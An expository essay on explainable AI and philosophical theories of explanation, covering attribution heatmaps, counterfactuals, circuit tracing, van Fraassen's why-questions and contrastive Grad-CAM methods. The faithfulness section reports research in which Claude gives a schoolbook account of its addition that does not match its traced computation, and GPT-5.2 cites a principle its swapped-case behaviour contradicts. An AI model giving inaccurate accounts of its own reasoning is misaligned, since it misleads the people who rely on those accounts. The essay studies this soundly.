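# How context and domain knowledge shape explanations of neural network decisions

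## Trained networks and the main kinds of explanation

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour comes mostly from numbers set during training, rather than from rules a programmer wrote. People who rely on a network's output often want to know why the network produced it, and research on this problem is called explainable AI. The problem is older than today's networks. In the 1970s, users of MYCIN, a research program for diagnosing blood infections, could ask which of its hand-coded rules had contributed to a diagnosis. MYCIN could answer by listing those rules, but a trained network contains no such rules.

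### From a picture to a decision

The simplest case is a classifier, a network that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes. *Explanatory Paradigms in Neural Networks* (AlRegib and Prabhushankar, 2022) describes one that recognises birds, using a photograph of a spoonbill, a pink wading bird with a long flat beak, as the example input. The photograph enters the network as a long list of numbers, one or more for each pixel. Layers of simple units called neurons multiply these numbers by learned weights, add up the results and pass them on to the next layer. The values the neurons take on are called activations. Finally, the network produces one raw score, or logit, for each class and outputs the class with the highest logit, such as "spoonbill".

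During training, a program compares the network's answer with the correct label, computes a penalty for the error, and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the penalty. It finds that direction from a gradient, which measures how much one number changes per small change in another. For example, if brightening a pixel by 0.01 raises a class's score by 0.02, the gradient of that score with respect to that pixel is about 2. Many explanation methods also use gradients after training, but they keep the weights fixed and compute how a score would respond to small changes in the picture. A large gradient means the score is sensitive to small changes in that pixel, but it may not predict the effect of a larger change, such as painting out a bird's whole beak.

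Anyone who has a network's file can read every weight in it. Sheh and Monteath (2026), in *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis*, grant that a printout of all weights and activations is technically a true account of the decision, but it is useless to a reader for all but the most trivial problems. This is partly because networks can be very large. The language model GPT-3, from 2020, has 175 billion parameters. Even a much smaller network would be hard to read, because it forms its own features during training and mixes them together, and no weight is labeled with a feature such as "beak". By contrast, a decision tree reaches its answer through a series of yes-or-no tests, each using a feature that a person chose and named.

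Researchers disagree about how much individual neurons mix unrelated concepts. In one image model, for example, the same neuron became active for the face of a cat and for the front end of a car. Such findings persuaded much of the field that interpreting single neurons was hopeless. Cammarata, who had helped establish that conclusion, took it back in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026). Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of neurons in one language model have one main function, counting each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind disputes it, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* (2026). In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer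 of the cases they sampled. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. So even if every neuron were interpretable, explaining a given decision would still require working out which neurons mattered and how they combined.

### The main families

An explanation therefore has to leave almost everything out, and the methods differ in what they keep.

Feature attribution scores each input feature, such as a pixel or a word, by how much it contributed to the output. For images, the scores usually appear as a heatmap over the picture. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) describes several ways to compute them. Some techniques delete or mask one feature at a time and record how much the output changes, while others use gradients. LIME, introduced in 2016, fits a simple model that imitates the network near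 one input and takes the scores from that model. Shapley methods, which come from game theory, add a feature to many different combinations of the other features and average its contribution. All these methods show which features mattered but reveal little about how they mattered. In Sun's example, a model checks a claim against a piece of evidence, and the top-scoring words might be "Rodney", "California" and "USA". The match between "Rodney" in the claim and "Rodney" in the evidence supports the verdict, but word-by-word scores can't show that match.

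A counterfactual explanation identifies what would have to be different for the output to change. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two patients whose records differ only in age. A language model predicts heart disease for one and not for the other, so age made the difference, at least for patients with that record. This can be found without looking inside the network. Counterfactuals are also useful to people who want to do something about a decision, such as a loan applicant after a refusal. But a single decision can have many counterfactuals, and Sheh and Monteath note that a full answer becomes very complicated where the boundary between two outputs is irregular.

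Concept-based explanations use the terms that people use, which are often more helpful than scores for pixels or single words. A radiologist, for example, looks for a haemorrhage and would learn little from the score for one pixel. A researcher might collect pictures of striped things, find the pattern of activations that distinguishes them from other pictures, and test whether strengthening that pattern raises the score for "zebra". Other researchers look for concepts that nobody specified in advance, usually with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild the first network's activations from a few recurring patterns at a time. Šekrst and Geld (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that nothing in this training requires the patterns to mean anything to a person. A person or another model names each pattern afterwards by looking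 at the inputs that trigger it most strongly and guessing what they share. The name may describe only something that tends to accompany the real trigger.

A system can also explain a decision by showing similar examples. Given the spoonbill, it might retrieve the training photographs that produced the most similar activations. Sheh and Monteath value such examples because they help users judge how a system will handle cases they haven't seen. The examples are easy to understand, but the reader has to guess how the pictures are alike. If they show five pink birds standing in shallow water, the network might be relying on the colour, the beak or the water.

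Mechanistic interpretability explains a network's behaviour through its internal parts and their causal roles. It typically identifies a circuit, a set of parts and connections that together carry out a step in the computation. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how researchers asked the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state where Dallas is located. They found that internal features for Texas became active on the way to the answer, "Austin". When they swapped these for California features, the output changed to "Sacramento". The swap matters because, as Šekrst and Geld stress, a traced path is only a hypothesis until someone intervenes on it.

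Anthropic reported that analysing a prompt of only tens of words took a few hours of human effort, and that the method captured only a fraction of the total computation. The traced features also belonged to a substitute network, which the researchers had trained to imitate the original. That weakness may be avoidable. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) traced circuits on a model's own neurons and found that these were as sparse a set of building blocks as sparse-autoencoder features. Even so, Anthropic has become less ambitious about explaining whole networks this way. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes a shift over the past year towards work with nearer-term safety uses, such as finding the causes of unwanted behaviour.

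Finally, a language model can produce an explanation as ordinary text. Often this text is the model's reply when a user asks for reasons. A newer technique describes the model's activations instead. In Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), one copy of a model turns an activation into an English description, and another copy tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. The closer the rebuilt activation is to the original, the better the description scores. Anthropic warns that the descriptions can be wrong, and cites one that mentioned a white jacket that appeared nowhere in the source text. Šekrst and Geld object to the scoring itself, arguing that a sentence can carry enough information to identify an activation and still misdescribe what the activation does.

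### What gets explained, and when

Most of these techniques give post hoc explanations, which are produced after a trained network has made its decision. The alternative is to use a model simple enough to read, such as a short decision tree. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues for this approach when the stakes are high. However, the type of model doesn't guarantee that people can read it. Sheh and Monteath give the example of points on a plane whose class depends only on which side of the line y = x they fall. A person can state that rule in one sentence, but a decision tree that tests one coordinate at a time has to approximate the diagonal with a staircase. This produces many if-then rules, which together are about as uninformative as a network's weights.

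Explanations also differ in what they explain, called the explanandum. A local explanation, such as a heatmap for one photograph, covers a single output, while a global explanation covers how the model behaves in general. For example, one image classifier had learned to spot horses by a copyright tag that appeared on many horse pictures. A heatmap for a single picture might highlight the tag, but finding out whether the classifier depends on tags in general requires checking many pictures, preferably including horses without tags and tags without horses.

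Even then, it may remain unclear where the behavior came from. Sheh and Monteath give the example of a military system that mistakes a turtle for a weapon. Its operators would want to know which parts of the image led to the error. They would also want to know how the training data produced it, to help them predict where it will happen again.

### Faithful and plausible

Researchers judge explanations by two standards that are easy to confuse. Faithfulness is how well an explanation matches what the network computes. Plausibility is how convincing it seems to a person, whether or not it is faithful.

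Anthropic's 2025 work includes an example of a model's explanation differing from its computation. The researchers found that when Claude adds 36 and 59, it runs two computations in parallel. One estimates the rough size of the sum and the other works out the last digit exactly, and together they give 95. When a user asks how it got the answer, Claude describes the method taught in schools, adding the units and carrying the 1. That explanation is plausible to people who learned the method, but it doesn't match the computation the researchers traced. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from text written by people, but had to develop its own way of doing it. Kantamneni and Tegmark, in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, also describe a method unlike the one taught in schools. They found that three mid-sized language models represent numbers as a kind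 of helix, and propose that the models add by manipulating it. The conclusion that Claude's explanation is unfaithful depends on the tracing being right, and Anthropic concedes that some of the mechanisms it sees may be artefacts of its tools.

Faithfulness is also different from correctness, since an explanation can accurately describe how a model reached a wrong answer. A wrong answer with a convincing explanation is more worrying. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) cites studies in which people often found language models' explanations persuasive even when the predictions were incorrect.

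A language model's explanations of its own answers can still help predict its behavior. Mayne and colleagues tested 18 language models by having other models predict their answers to slightly altered cases, with and without the original explanation. Seeing the explanations closed between 11% and 37% of the gap between the predictors' original accuracy and perfect prediction. But between 5% and 15% of the explanations led every predictor to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between staying on course, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It stayed on course and cited a principle of not taking active measures, but it swerved when the sexes were swapped. The test can also miss false explanations that lead to correct predictions. For example, someone who believed Claude's false account of adding by carrying the 1 would still predict its sums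 correctly.

### Two questions about one bird

AlRegib and Prabhushankar use their spoonbill example to show that an explanation can be fine for one question and useless for another. A child asks "why a spoonbill?", and the explanation highlights the bird's head and body, including the flat beak and round pink shape. An ornithologist knows that flamingos have the same body shape and colour, and asks "why a spoonbill rather than a flamingo?" The flamingo is the contrast class, the alternative that the questioner has in mind. Pointing to a pink body does not answer this question, so the explanation now highlights the neck, which lacks the flamingo's S-shape. If the question is "why a spoonbill rather than a fox?", the whole bird becomes relevant again.

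The photograph, the network and the output stay the same, but the explanation depends on the question. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen built a theory of explanation around this dependence. A method can answer the ornithologist's question numerically by using the scores of both classes. This question-specific explanation differs from a generic one, like a standard heatmap, which is the same whatever the reader wants to know.

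Researchers disagree about four aspects of explanations like these. The first is adequacy, or what an explanation has to achieve. Sheh and Monteath think a plausible story may be enough when a service robot has taken an odd route round a building, but they want the true reason when the question is legal compliance or the safety of a self-driving car. The second is generality, or whether a single technique could serve all such purposes. Sun concludes that no one form of explanation is enough across all tasks. The third is specificity. AlRegib and Prabhushankar call an explanation complete only if it can answer every relevant question someone might pose, whereas a standard heatmap isn't made to answer any particular question. The fourth is who should judge the results. The ornithologist can see that a pink body fails to rule out a flamingo, which the child can't. But knowing about birds doesn't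 help the ornithologist see what the network computed, and the ornithologist may approve of the neck as an explanation simply because it is the right answer about birds.

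## Explanation as an answer to a question

In *The Scientific Image* (1980), van Fraassen defines an explanation as an answer to a why-question. As with the spoonbill, the same words can express several such questions. "Why did Adam eat the apple?" might mean why Adam rather than someone else, why the apple rather than another fruit, or why he ate it rather than handing it back to Eve. "Because he was hungry" answers the third question but not the second.

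### The parts of a why-question

Suppose a bank's network refuses a loan and the applicant asks why. The topic is the fact to explain, that the network refused this application. The contrast class contains the topic and its alternatives. The applicant might be asking why the network refused the loan rather than approved it, or why it refused them rather than their neighbour. The relevance relation determines what sort of thing counts as a reason. Someone who asks why blood circulates may want to know what moves it (the heart) or what it is for (carrying oxygen to the tissues). Similarly, the applicant may want to know which entries in the record led to the refusal, while a journalist may want to know what the bank gains by refusing such people.

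Van Fraassen writes the question as a triple, with P for the topic, X for the contrast class and R for the relevance relation:

Q = ⟨P, X, R⟩

A direct answer has the form "P, in contrast to the rest of X, because A". A bank might tell an applicant, "The network refused your application rather than approving it because you missed two payments last year." The bank is claiming that the network refused the application, that it didn't approve it, and that the applicant missed the payments. The word "because" adds only that missed payments are the kind of reason the applicant asked for, not that they are a good reason.

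Some questions call for a correction instead of an answer. "Why me rather than my neighbour?" rests on a false assumption if the network refused the neighbour too. Changing the contrast class can also make a good answer inadequate. Van Fraassen's example is paresis, a disease that only people with untreated syphilis get, and only some of them. Untreated syphilis explains why one brother has paresis and the others don't, but not why he has it and the other members of his country club don't, if they all had untreated syphilis too. Similarly, two missed payments no longer explain a loan refusal once the applicant asks for a comparison with people who also missed two payments but got their loans.

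Van Fraassen judges an answer by how likely it is to be true, how strongly it favours the topic over the alternatives, and how it compares with other answers. Measuring the second means ignoring the fact that the refusal happened, since otherwise its probability is already 1 and nothing could raise it. If the network refuses 30% of all applicants but 90% of those with two missed payments, the missed payments strongly favour refusal. They are also a better answer than the applicant's postcode if the network refuses more people from that postcode only because more of them have missed payments, since the payment record then makes the postcode irrelevant.

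An answer can favour a topic while making it less likely. In one of van Fraassen's examples there are 1,000 possible outcomes, and ten of them, including the one that occurred, start with a probability of 0.099 each. After the answer, the probability of the actual outcome drops to 0.090, but every other outcome now has a probability of about 0.001, so the actual outcome is about a hundred times as likely as any other. Van Fraassen offers no formula for combining these tests, and he admits that he can't say much about which background knowledge to set aside. He was less confident in this part of the theory than in his account of questions.

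Answers to different questions can't always be added together. Van Fraassen borrows an example from the philosopher Norwood Russell Hanson, in which a physician blames a road death on haemorrhage, a barrister on the driver's negligence, a carriage-builder on faulty brakes and a town planner on tall shrubbery at the turning. The planner imagines lower shrubs but the same car, while the carriage-builder imagines better brakes on the same road, and nobody can do both at once. A loan refusal has the same structure, since the applicant imagines giving the same network a different record, while a regulator may imagine giving the same record to a different network.

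For this reason, van Fraassen holds that even an all-knowing being would lack a complete explanation. It could answer every question, but its information would explain nothing until someone asked one. The same is true of a printout of a network's weights, since even a reader with unlimited patience would need a question to know which parts matter.

### Can anything explain anything?

The best-known objection, raised by Kitcher and Salmon (1987) in *Van Fraassen on Explanation*, is that the formal definition places no limits on the relevance relation. In mathematics, a relation is just a set of pairs, so one could take any truth, such as "Lisbon lies on the Tagus", and define a relation that links it only to the loan question. Lisbon's location would then count as a relevant reason for the refusal. Lloyd and Anderson (1993), in *Empiricism, Objectivity, and Explanation*, quote the general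 conclusion that for any two truths there is some context in which the first is the only explanation of the second.

Kitcher and Salmon also gave a less artificial example. Someone asks why John F. Kennedy died on 22 November 1963 rather than on another day that year, and the relevance relation is the influence of the stars. The answer accurately lists the positions of the stars and planets, and a believer in astrology can derive the date from them.

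Lloyd and Anderson, following Alan Richardson, reply that this misreads the theory. Van Fraassen restricts relevance in his prose, though not in the formal definition, when he writes that "no factor is explanatorily relevant unless it is scientifically relevant". Accepted science fixes the range of possible reasons, and the context selects from it. Since science doesn't recognise any influence of the stars on assassinations, the right response is to reject the question rather than grade answers to it.

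This deals with the example but leads to a second difficulty, also raised by Kitcher and Salmon. Van Fraassen believes that a scientific theory only has to fit what people can observe, and that explanatory power is no extra sign of its truth. Kitcher and Salmon argue that if he needs genuine relevance relations to avoid "anything goes", he has to accept that theories have an objective virtue beyond that fit. Lloyd and Anderson answer that people can find out what is objectively relevant only through the theories they accept. They imagine a study in which one of several subjects developed lung cancer, and someone asks how that person's smoking history explains it. Jane, who accepts the medical theory, answers that the subject smoked two packs a day for twenty years. Dick thinks smoking is irrelevant because a tarot reader told him so. He has no scientific ground for rejecting the question,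 so at most he can say that he doesn't know the answer. A philosopher who thinks relevance is a fact independent of anyone's theories would treat Jane and Dick the same way.

Salmon wanted to supplement the theory with Peter Railton's "ideal explanatory text", a full account of everything objectively relevant to an event. Any actual explanation would convey part of this text. Lloyd and Anderson object that nobody can consult it, so in practice scientists rely on current theory instead. For a trained network, much of the text does exist in the file of weights, but the file doesn't indicate which part the applicant was asking about.

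The reply succeeds for Kennedy but needs adjusting for networks, where the limit on relevance comes from how the network behaves rather than from the science of borrowing. Loan forms often ask for a date of birth, and a network could have learned, through some accident in its training data, to give lower scores to people born in early November. Star sign would then be relevant to the refusal, even though it has no effect on whether people repay. Anyone able to run the network can check this by changing the date of birth and running it again, which makes the objection easier to answer for networks than for most of nature.

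### Narrowing a question about one prediction

*From Explanations to Interpretability and Back* (Räz, 2024) sorts explanations in machine learning by what they explain and what they use to explain it. Either could be a part of the world, the data collected from it, the function from inputs to outputs, the model that computes the function, or the procedure that trained the model. A heatmap typically uses the model to explain one output. An auditor who cannot see inside the model can feed it new data and use the responses to explain the function.

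Räz argues that the applicant may not want the model explained but may still want an explanation of the refusal that draws on the model and its training. Such an explanation could contain things that nobody could learn from the inputs and outputs alone. People sometimes overlook this when they claim that those affected by a decision don't care how the model works inside.

Explanations of the same type can still answer different questions. Räz lists several that one might ask about a single prediction, which look like this for the loan:

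| Question | What an answer would draw on |
|---|---|
| Why did this applicant get a refusal? | Potentially everything, from the record to the training data |
| Why a refusal rather than an approval from the same network? | What generally separates refusals from approvals |
| Which similar records would the network have approved? | The network's outputs for records close to this one |
| Which record did the network use? | The applicant's data, including any mistakes in it |
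| Which function or model produced the refusal? | The network itself, which raises the question of why the bank chose it |

The first three questions become steadily narrower. The answer to the third is a counterfactual explanation, which leaves out the network's behaviour on very different records.

Some researchers, including Tim Miller, have suggested that all explanations are contrastive, but Räz disagrees. The first question in the table names no alternative, yet if the bank used a simple formula with a few variables, it could answer in full by describing the formula. The fourth isn't even a why-question, but if the network had used someone else's record, the answer might be all the applicant needed. *Explanation's Many Contrasts* takes the opposing view, arguing that even the plain question about Adam and the apple can be rephrased as a contrast. Adding "rather than not getting a refusal"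 would do this to the first question, but it wouldn't indicate whether to imagine a different record or a different network, which was also the problem with the planner and the carriage-builder. Which contrast people choose matters more than whether every question contains one.

Räz's more practical concern is that a contrast between inputs can hide what most needs explaining. "You would have got the loan with one fewer missed payment" takes the network as given and changes only the applicant's record, so it doesn't prompt anyone to ask whether the bank should have used this network at all. That question is serious for loans because most loan records are tabular, the kind of data that fits in a spreadsheet, and Räz cites evidence that readable models can predict about as well as opaque ones on such data. Räz concludes that if this evidence is right, people should prefer the readable models.

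Räz sees no harm in letting context determine what someone is asking and which parts of the system an explanation may use. A layperson may also need a simpler answer than an expert who asks the same question. A simplified answer may mislead readers who don't know what it leaves out, but listing every omission would again give them too much to take in. Räz suggests having an expert explain the omissions that matter for the reader's goals, which takes more work than giving everyone the same summary.

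Räz rejects radical context dependence, where the context also determines which answers are acceptable, perhaps according to the questioner's mood. If the applicant asks which similar records the network would have approved, the correct answer depends on where the network switches from refusal to approval. People can reasonably disagree about what makes two records similar, but once they agree on a measure, an answer that names a record the network would refuse is wrong, even if it satisfies the applicant.

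### Building the purpose into the definition

Nyrup and Robinson (2022), in *Explanatory pragmatism*, make purpose part of what "explainable" means. They start from the idea that understanding something involves being able to draw useful inferences about it. Someone could learn many facts about computers from a textbook and still be unable to work out why one had stopped working. Which inferences are useful depends on a person's purpose. In their example, Mo understands his fridge well enough to keep food fresh, but when it breaks he says he doesn't understand it and wishes Jill were there to repair it.

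Under their definition, a phenomenon is explainable by an explainer to an audience in a given conversation to the extent that the explainer can give the audience information that lets them draw the inferences they need for the purposes of that conversation. The phenomenon might be a whole model or one prediction, and the explainer might be a person or a program.

A rejected loan applicant who wants to be approved next time needs to infer which changes would reverse the decision, and a few similar records that the network would approve may be enough. Someone who wants to find out whether the bank discriminates needs to know how the network treats comparable people from different groups, and those records are of little use for that. So the question of whether the network is explainable is incomplete unless it names a purpose and an audience.

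The relevant purposes are the ones under discussion, which may not be the audience's own. For example, a regulator may insist that applicants be able to challenge the bank, even if a particular applicant has no interest in doing so. Nyrup and Robinson don't try to settle which purposes are important. They want people to argue about that openly, as an ethical question, instead of hiding it in a dispute about what an explanation is.

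Astrology is a problem for this account too, and Nyrup and Robinson concede more than van Fraassen's defenders do. Suppose an AI system predicts that a patient won't recover from a coma, and the conversation is meant only to help the relatives tell a coherent story about the illness, whether or not it is true. If the relatives believe in astrology, an astrological explanation would be a good one in that conversation. Nyrup and Robinson compare this to height. A man of 180 centimetres is tall for a miner and short for a basketball player, but once the comparison is clear, whether he is tall is a matter of fact. They add that truth nearly always matters as well, and that giving relatives only a coherent story could be paternalistic or manipulative.

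The comparison with height answers the objection that nothing is objective on this account, but it does less to prevent someone from picking a convenient purpose. If a bank only wanted to help applicants accept a refusal, the definition alone would not stop it from calling a comforting falsehood a good explanation. Critics would have to object to the bank's purpose, which Nyrup and Robinson think is the right thing to argue about, though in practice the bank usually decides what its explanations are for.

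Nyrup and five colleagues revised the framework in *Explanatory Pragmatism 2.0*, as Aarhus University's *New article by Rune Nyrup* (2026) reports. In the 2022 definition, an explainer conveys information to an audience. The new version treats explanation as an interaction, and they apply it to feature attribution, interface design and classroom teaching about AI. They argue that the quality of an explanation depends both on technical properties such as faithfulness and on how well it suits the participants' goals, tools and contexts. Faithfulness had no explicit place in the original definition, where accuracy mattered only if the purpose called for it.

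### Relative to a purpose, but right or wrong

Other researchers hold that an explanation's adequacy depends on facts about the model, whatever the reader's purpose. Räz attributes a strict version of this view to Cynthia Rudin, who objects that post hoc explanations only approximate the model and so misrepresent it. Räz shares the concern but thinks an explanation must both rest on facts and be understandable to people, and that these demands conflict. Most explanations therefore distort something. Räz asks researchers to label the distortions but notes that later work often drops the labels.

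The methods also rest on different ideas of what the relevant facts are. In *Onto-Epistemological Analysis of AI Explanations*, Mattioli, Petersen and colleagues (2025) compared the assumptions behind several heatmap methods that send signals backwards through the network. The simplest method displays gradients, on the assumption that the explanation is already in the network and that calculus will recover it. Integrated Gradients, a related method, can explain an input only by comparing it with a reference input. The inventors of a third method, Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation, supported it mostly by showing that its heatmaps looked right to people.

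A gradient is an objective fact about a network, but it could still be a bad answer for an applicant who wants to know how a large change, such as clearing a debt, would affect the decision. So a view of explanation that relies only on facts about the model still needs a question, though it may leave that question unstated.

Purposes and facts are therefore less opposed than they first appear. Woodward and Ross (2021), in *Notes to Scientific Explanation*, would call a theory of explanation thoroughly pragmatic only if some dependence on context remains once the context is explicit. Little remains in the loan case. The bank's purpose determines which test to run but does not influence the result. Once the bank has specified the same network, the same applicant and one fewer missed payment, it can run the network and see whether the refusal becomes an approval.

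How faithful an explanation needs to be also depends on its purpose. Suppose the bank blames a low income when the network relied on the applicant's postcode, where most people have low incomes. As with Claude's false account of its addition, a neighbour who believed the bank could still predict most of the network's decisions about people in the area. But an applicant who got a pay rise and applied again would still be rejected. People who want to change an output generally need to know what the network responds to.

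### From the model to the world

A faithful explanation of the refusal would still leave open whether missed payments cause people to default on loans, because that question is about borrowers rather than the network. Scientists in fields from neuroscience to economics still use post hoc explanations to draw conclusions about the world. Oh and Jin (2026) argue in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* that these inferences need more support than they usually get.

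Oh and Jin describe a chain in which an explanation approximates a model and the model approximates a phenomenon. Scientists check the model's reliability by comparing its predictions with what happens, and the explanation's faithfulness by comparing it with the model. Neither check tests how the phenomenon works, so Oh and Jin conclude that even perfect scores on both wouldn't show that the model works the same way as the phenomenon.

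Their first case involves networks that detected a viral respiratory infection in chest X-rays. The networks did well on images held back from training, and heatmaps showed what they relied on, including cloudy areas of lung, the edges of the image, and the markers that radiographers use to indicate left and right. Swapping a marker between a positive and a negative image changed the output far more than swapping a random patch of the same size. The positive and negative images had come from different sources, so features of the source correlated with the diagnosis. The networks lost about half their performance at new hospitals. The heatmaps were faithful, but recognising that the markers were a problem required knowledge of radiology and of where the images came from.

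In the second case, Oh and Jin suppose that sick patients are positioned differently from healthy ones in every hospital where anyone can test a model. A model that relies on posture and one that relies on signs of disease would then make identical predictions, and more data of the same kind would never distinguish them. A faithful explanation might show that one model relies on posture, but not whether posture is part of the disease. A sick patient positioned like a healthy one would reveal which feature a model uses, but such patients never occur naturally, so researchers would have to add signs of disease to an image without changing the posture, or find a ward that positions everyone the same way. Both require knowledge that the model and its explanation don't provide.

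The third case is a model that matches the phenomenon on every possible input. Two such models could compute the same outputs by different internal steps, with only one working as the phenomenon does. Both would be perfectly reliable and could have perfectly faithful explanations. Oh and Jin argue that a scientist with the right model would hold a true belief by luck, since the same reliability and faithfulness would have supported a false belief about the other model. They apply this argument to circuits as well as heatmaps, because a more detailed description of a network still describes only the network.

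The argument about luck relies on a demanding standard, since most scientific evidence is compatible with its conclusion being false and scientists still count it as evidence. If models that keep working across many hospitals were more likely than others to share the structure of the disease, their reliability would give some support to claims about that structure. Oh and Jin reply in effect that shared structure isn't typical, citing work by the philosopher Emily Sullivan on how far machine-learning models diverge from what they represent. Their argument is convincing against treating a faithful explanation as proof, but less so against treating it as weak evidence.

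They still give such explanations a role in science. With support from existing theory or further experiments, an explanation of a reliable model can suggest how a phenomenon might work, which philosophers call a how-possibly explanation. Alone, it can't establish how the phenomenon actually works. Designers might try to avoid this limit by building known causes into the model, so that it can only learn solutions with the right overall structure. Oh and Jin accept that a faithful explanation of such a model could describe the real structure, at the level of detail the designers had fixed. But the designers would have supplied that structure themselves, so the evidence for it would be whatever had justified their assumption.

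## Computing why one class rather than another

A model with three features can show how the contrast class changes an explanation. Suppose a program records whether an animal has a pink body, a flat bill and an S-shaped neck, writing 1 for yes and 0 for no, so the spoonbill is (1, 1, 0). The program then scores each class by multiplying these numbers by that class's weights and adding the results.

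| Class | Pink body | Flat bill | S-shaped neck | Score for (1, 1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spoonbill | 2 | 1 | −1 | 3 |
| Flamingo | 2 | −1 | 2 | 1 |
| Fox | −2 | −1 | 0 | −3 |

To answer "why a spoonbill?", one can list what each feature adds to the spoonbill's score: 2 for the pink body, 1 for the bill and 0 for the neck. "Why a spoonbill rather than a flamingo?" is about the gap between two scores, so one subtracts the flamingo's weights from the spoonbill's before multiplying by the feature values. The contributions are then 0, 2 and 0, which add up to the gap of 2. The pink body contributes nothing because it supports both birds equally. With a fox as the alternative, the contributions are 4, 2 and 0, so the pink body contributes twice as much as it did to the spoonbill's score alone.

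The neck, which was the ornithologist's answer, contributes nothing here because the spoonbill has a 0 for "S-shaped neck" and any weight times 0 is 0. The calculation in effect compares the bird with an animal that has none of the three features. Comparing it with an actual flamingo would give the neck a nonzero contribution. In a photograph, a straight neck still takes up pixels, so a heatmap can highlight it.

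Subtracting one bird's ordinary contributions from the other's can be done by hand, but it requires the negative values, which many heatmaps omit. The flat bill contributes −1 to "flamingo", and without that number its contribution to the contrast falls from 2 to 1. Comparing two standard heatmaps may therefore give the wrong answer about why the network chose one bird rather than the other.

### Three questions about one photograph

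AlRegib and Prabhushankar apply this idea to image classifiers. They distinguish "why P?", "what if not P?" and "why P, rather than Q?", where P is the class the network predicted and Q is another class it has learned. In one photograph of a bullmastiff and a cat, the heatmap for "why a bullmastiff?" covers the dog's face, and the one for "what if the bullmastiff was not in the image?" covers the cat. The heatmap for "why a bullmastiff rather than a boxer?" covers the bullmastiff's heavy jowls and, oddly, the cat.

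All three heatmaps come from versions of Grad-CAM, a method from 2017. It works on a late layer of the network that holds a stack of small grids, A₁, A₂ and so on. Each grid records how strongly one learned pattern appears at each position in the picture. Grad-CAM computes the gradient of the class's logit, s(P), with respect to every cell of a grid, and averages these gradients to get one weight for the grid:

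αₖ = average over all positions of ∂s(P)/∂Aₖ

It then adds up the weighted grids and replaces negative values with zero, an operation called ReLU:

heatmap = ReLU(α₁A₁ + α₂A₂ + …)

The other two questions use the same procedure with a different gradient.

| Question | Method | Gradient used for the weights αₖ |
|---|---|---|
| Why P? | Grad-CAM | Gradient of s(P) |
| What if not P? | Counterfactual-CAM | Gradient of −s(P) |
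| Why P, rather than Q? | Contrast-CAM | Gradient of J(P, Q) |

Prabhushankar, Kwon and colleagues (2020) introduced Contrast-CAM in *Contrastive Explanations in Neural Networks*. The method uses a penalty J(P, Q), which is like the one used in training but computed as if Q were the correct label. Activations that increase it favour P over Q, so they get positive weights. With cross-entropy, the most common penalty for classifiers, the result differs slightly from subtracting one score from another, because it contrasts Q with all the other classes at once, each in proportion to its probability. This may be why the cat appears in the answer about the boxer, since evidence for a cat is also evidence against a boxer. The difference is small when the network is confident. In the bird model, where the spoonbill gets a probability of 88%, the contributions against the flamingo become roughly 0,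 1.8 and 0.

Counterfactual-CAM highlights regions that lower the dog's score, such as the cat in this photograph. It doesn't remove the dog and run the network again. If the cat's fur raised the scores for both animals, the heatmap would leave out the fur, even though the network might rely on it once the dog was gone. For the spoonbill, reversing the signs gives −2, −1 and 0, which ReLU would turn into a blank map.

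The paper's formal definitions don't always match its pictures. AlRegib and Prabhushankar define the features behind a contrastive answer as the intersection of those for P and those for Q. Taken literally, this intersection contains the features the two classes share, such as the pink body of the two birds, but the contrast should leave those features out.

One example uses images of underground rock, which geologists make by sending sound waves into the earth. The network classified part of an image as a fault, a break where layers of rock have slipped past each other. The heatmap for "why a fault?" covered the right area, but a reader could also have thought it highlighted a nearby salt dome, a mass of salt that has pushed up through the layers. The heatmap for "why a fault rather than a salt dome?" followed the fault more closely, which would be useful to a geologist who needs to know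 whether the network has confused the two.

The contrast can also expose a cue that people wouldn't use. AlRegib and Prabhushankar asked why a network trained on 14 kinds of traffic sign had classified a sign as a turn ban rather than a stop sign. Most people would answer that the word "STOP" was missing, but the heatmap highlighted the bottom left corner. The stop sign was the only one of the 14 with its shape, which they call hexagonal although stop signs are octagonal. They conclude that the network had learned to check for a straight edge in that corner, and report that the ordinary heatmap didn't reveal this. The contrastive heatmap alone doesn't prove their conclusion, but someone could test it by covering either that corner or the letters on a stop sign and seeing which affects the output more. If the corner matters more, the network might miss a stop sign when a hedge hides that corner.

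### Are the three answers complete?

AlRegib and Prabhushankar argue that the three answers together make up a complete explanation. They start with a network that has only two classes, whose probabilities must add up to 1. Then they split each probability according to whether a set of features T is present. For class P, this gives:

Pr(P) = Pr(T | P) × Pr(P) + Pr(not T | P) × Pr(P)

They do the same for Q, then match the terms with T to "why P?" and "why P, rather than Q?", and the terms with "not T" to "what if not P?". Because the terms add up to 1, the researchers conclude that the three heatmaps together account for all the network's probabilities.

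The equation is correct, but it holds for any T. For example, T could be "someone took this photograph on a Tuesday". If 90% of a collection are spoonbills and a seventh of those were taken on Tuesdays, the two terms are about 0.13 and 0.77, which add up to 0.9. The equation therefore can't show that a method has found the features the network uses. The requirement that a complete explanation maximise all these probabilities at the same time is also a problem, because Pr(T | P) and Pr(not T | P) always add up to 1, so any choice of features that raises one lowers the other.

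The paper also offers some practical evidence. In the rock images, the three heatmaps together highlight the whole picture, which the paper presents as visual confirmation. But a single heatmap that highlighted everything would pass the same test. The accuracy results are better evidence. Adding contrastive features to a classifier's usual ones improved its accuracy by 4% on distorted images and by 5.2% on images from a new source. This suggests that the contrasts contain useful information the network wasn't otherwise using, but it doesn't rule out that something else is missing.

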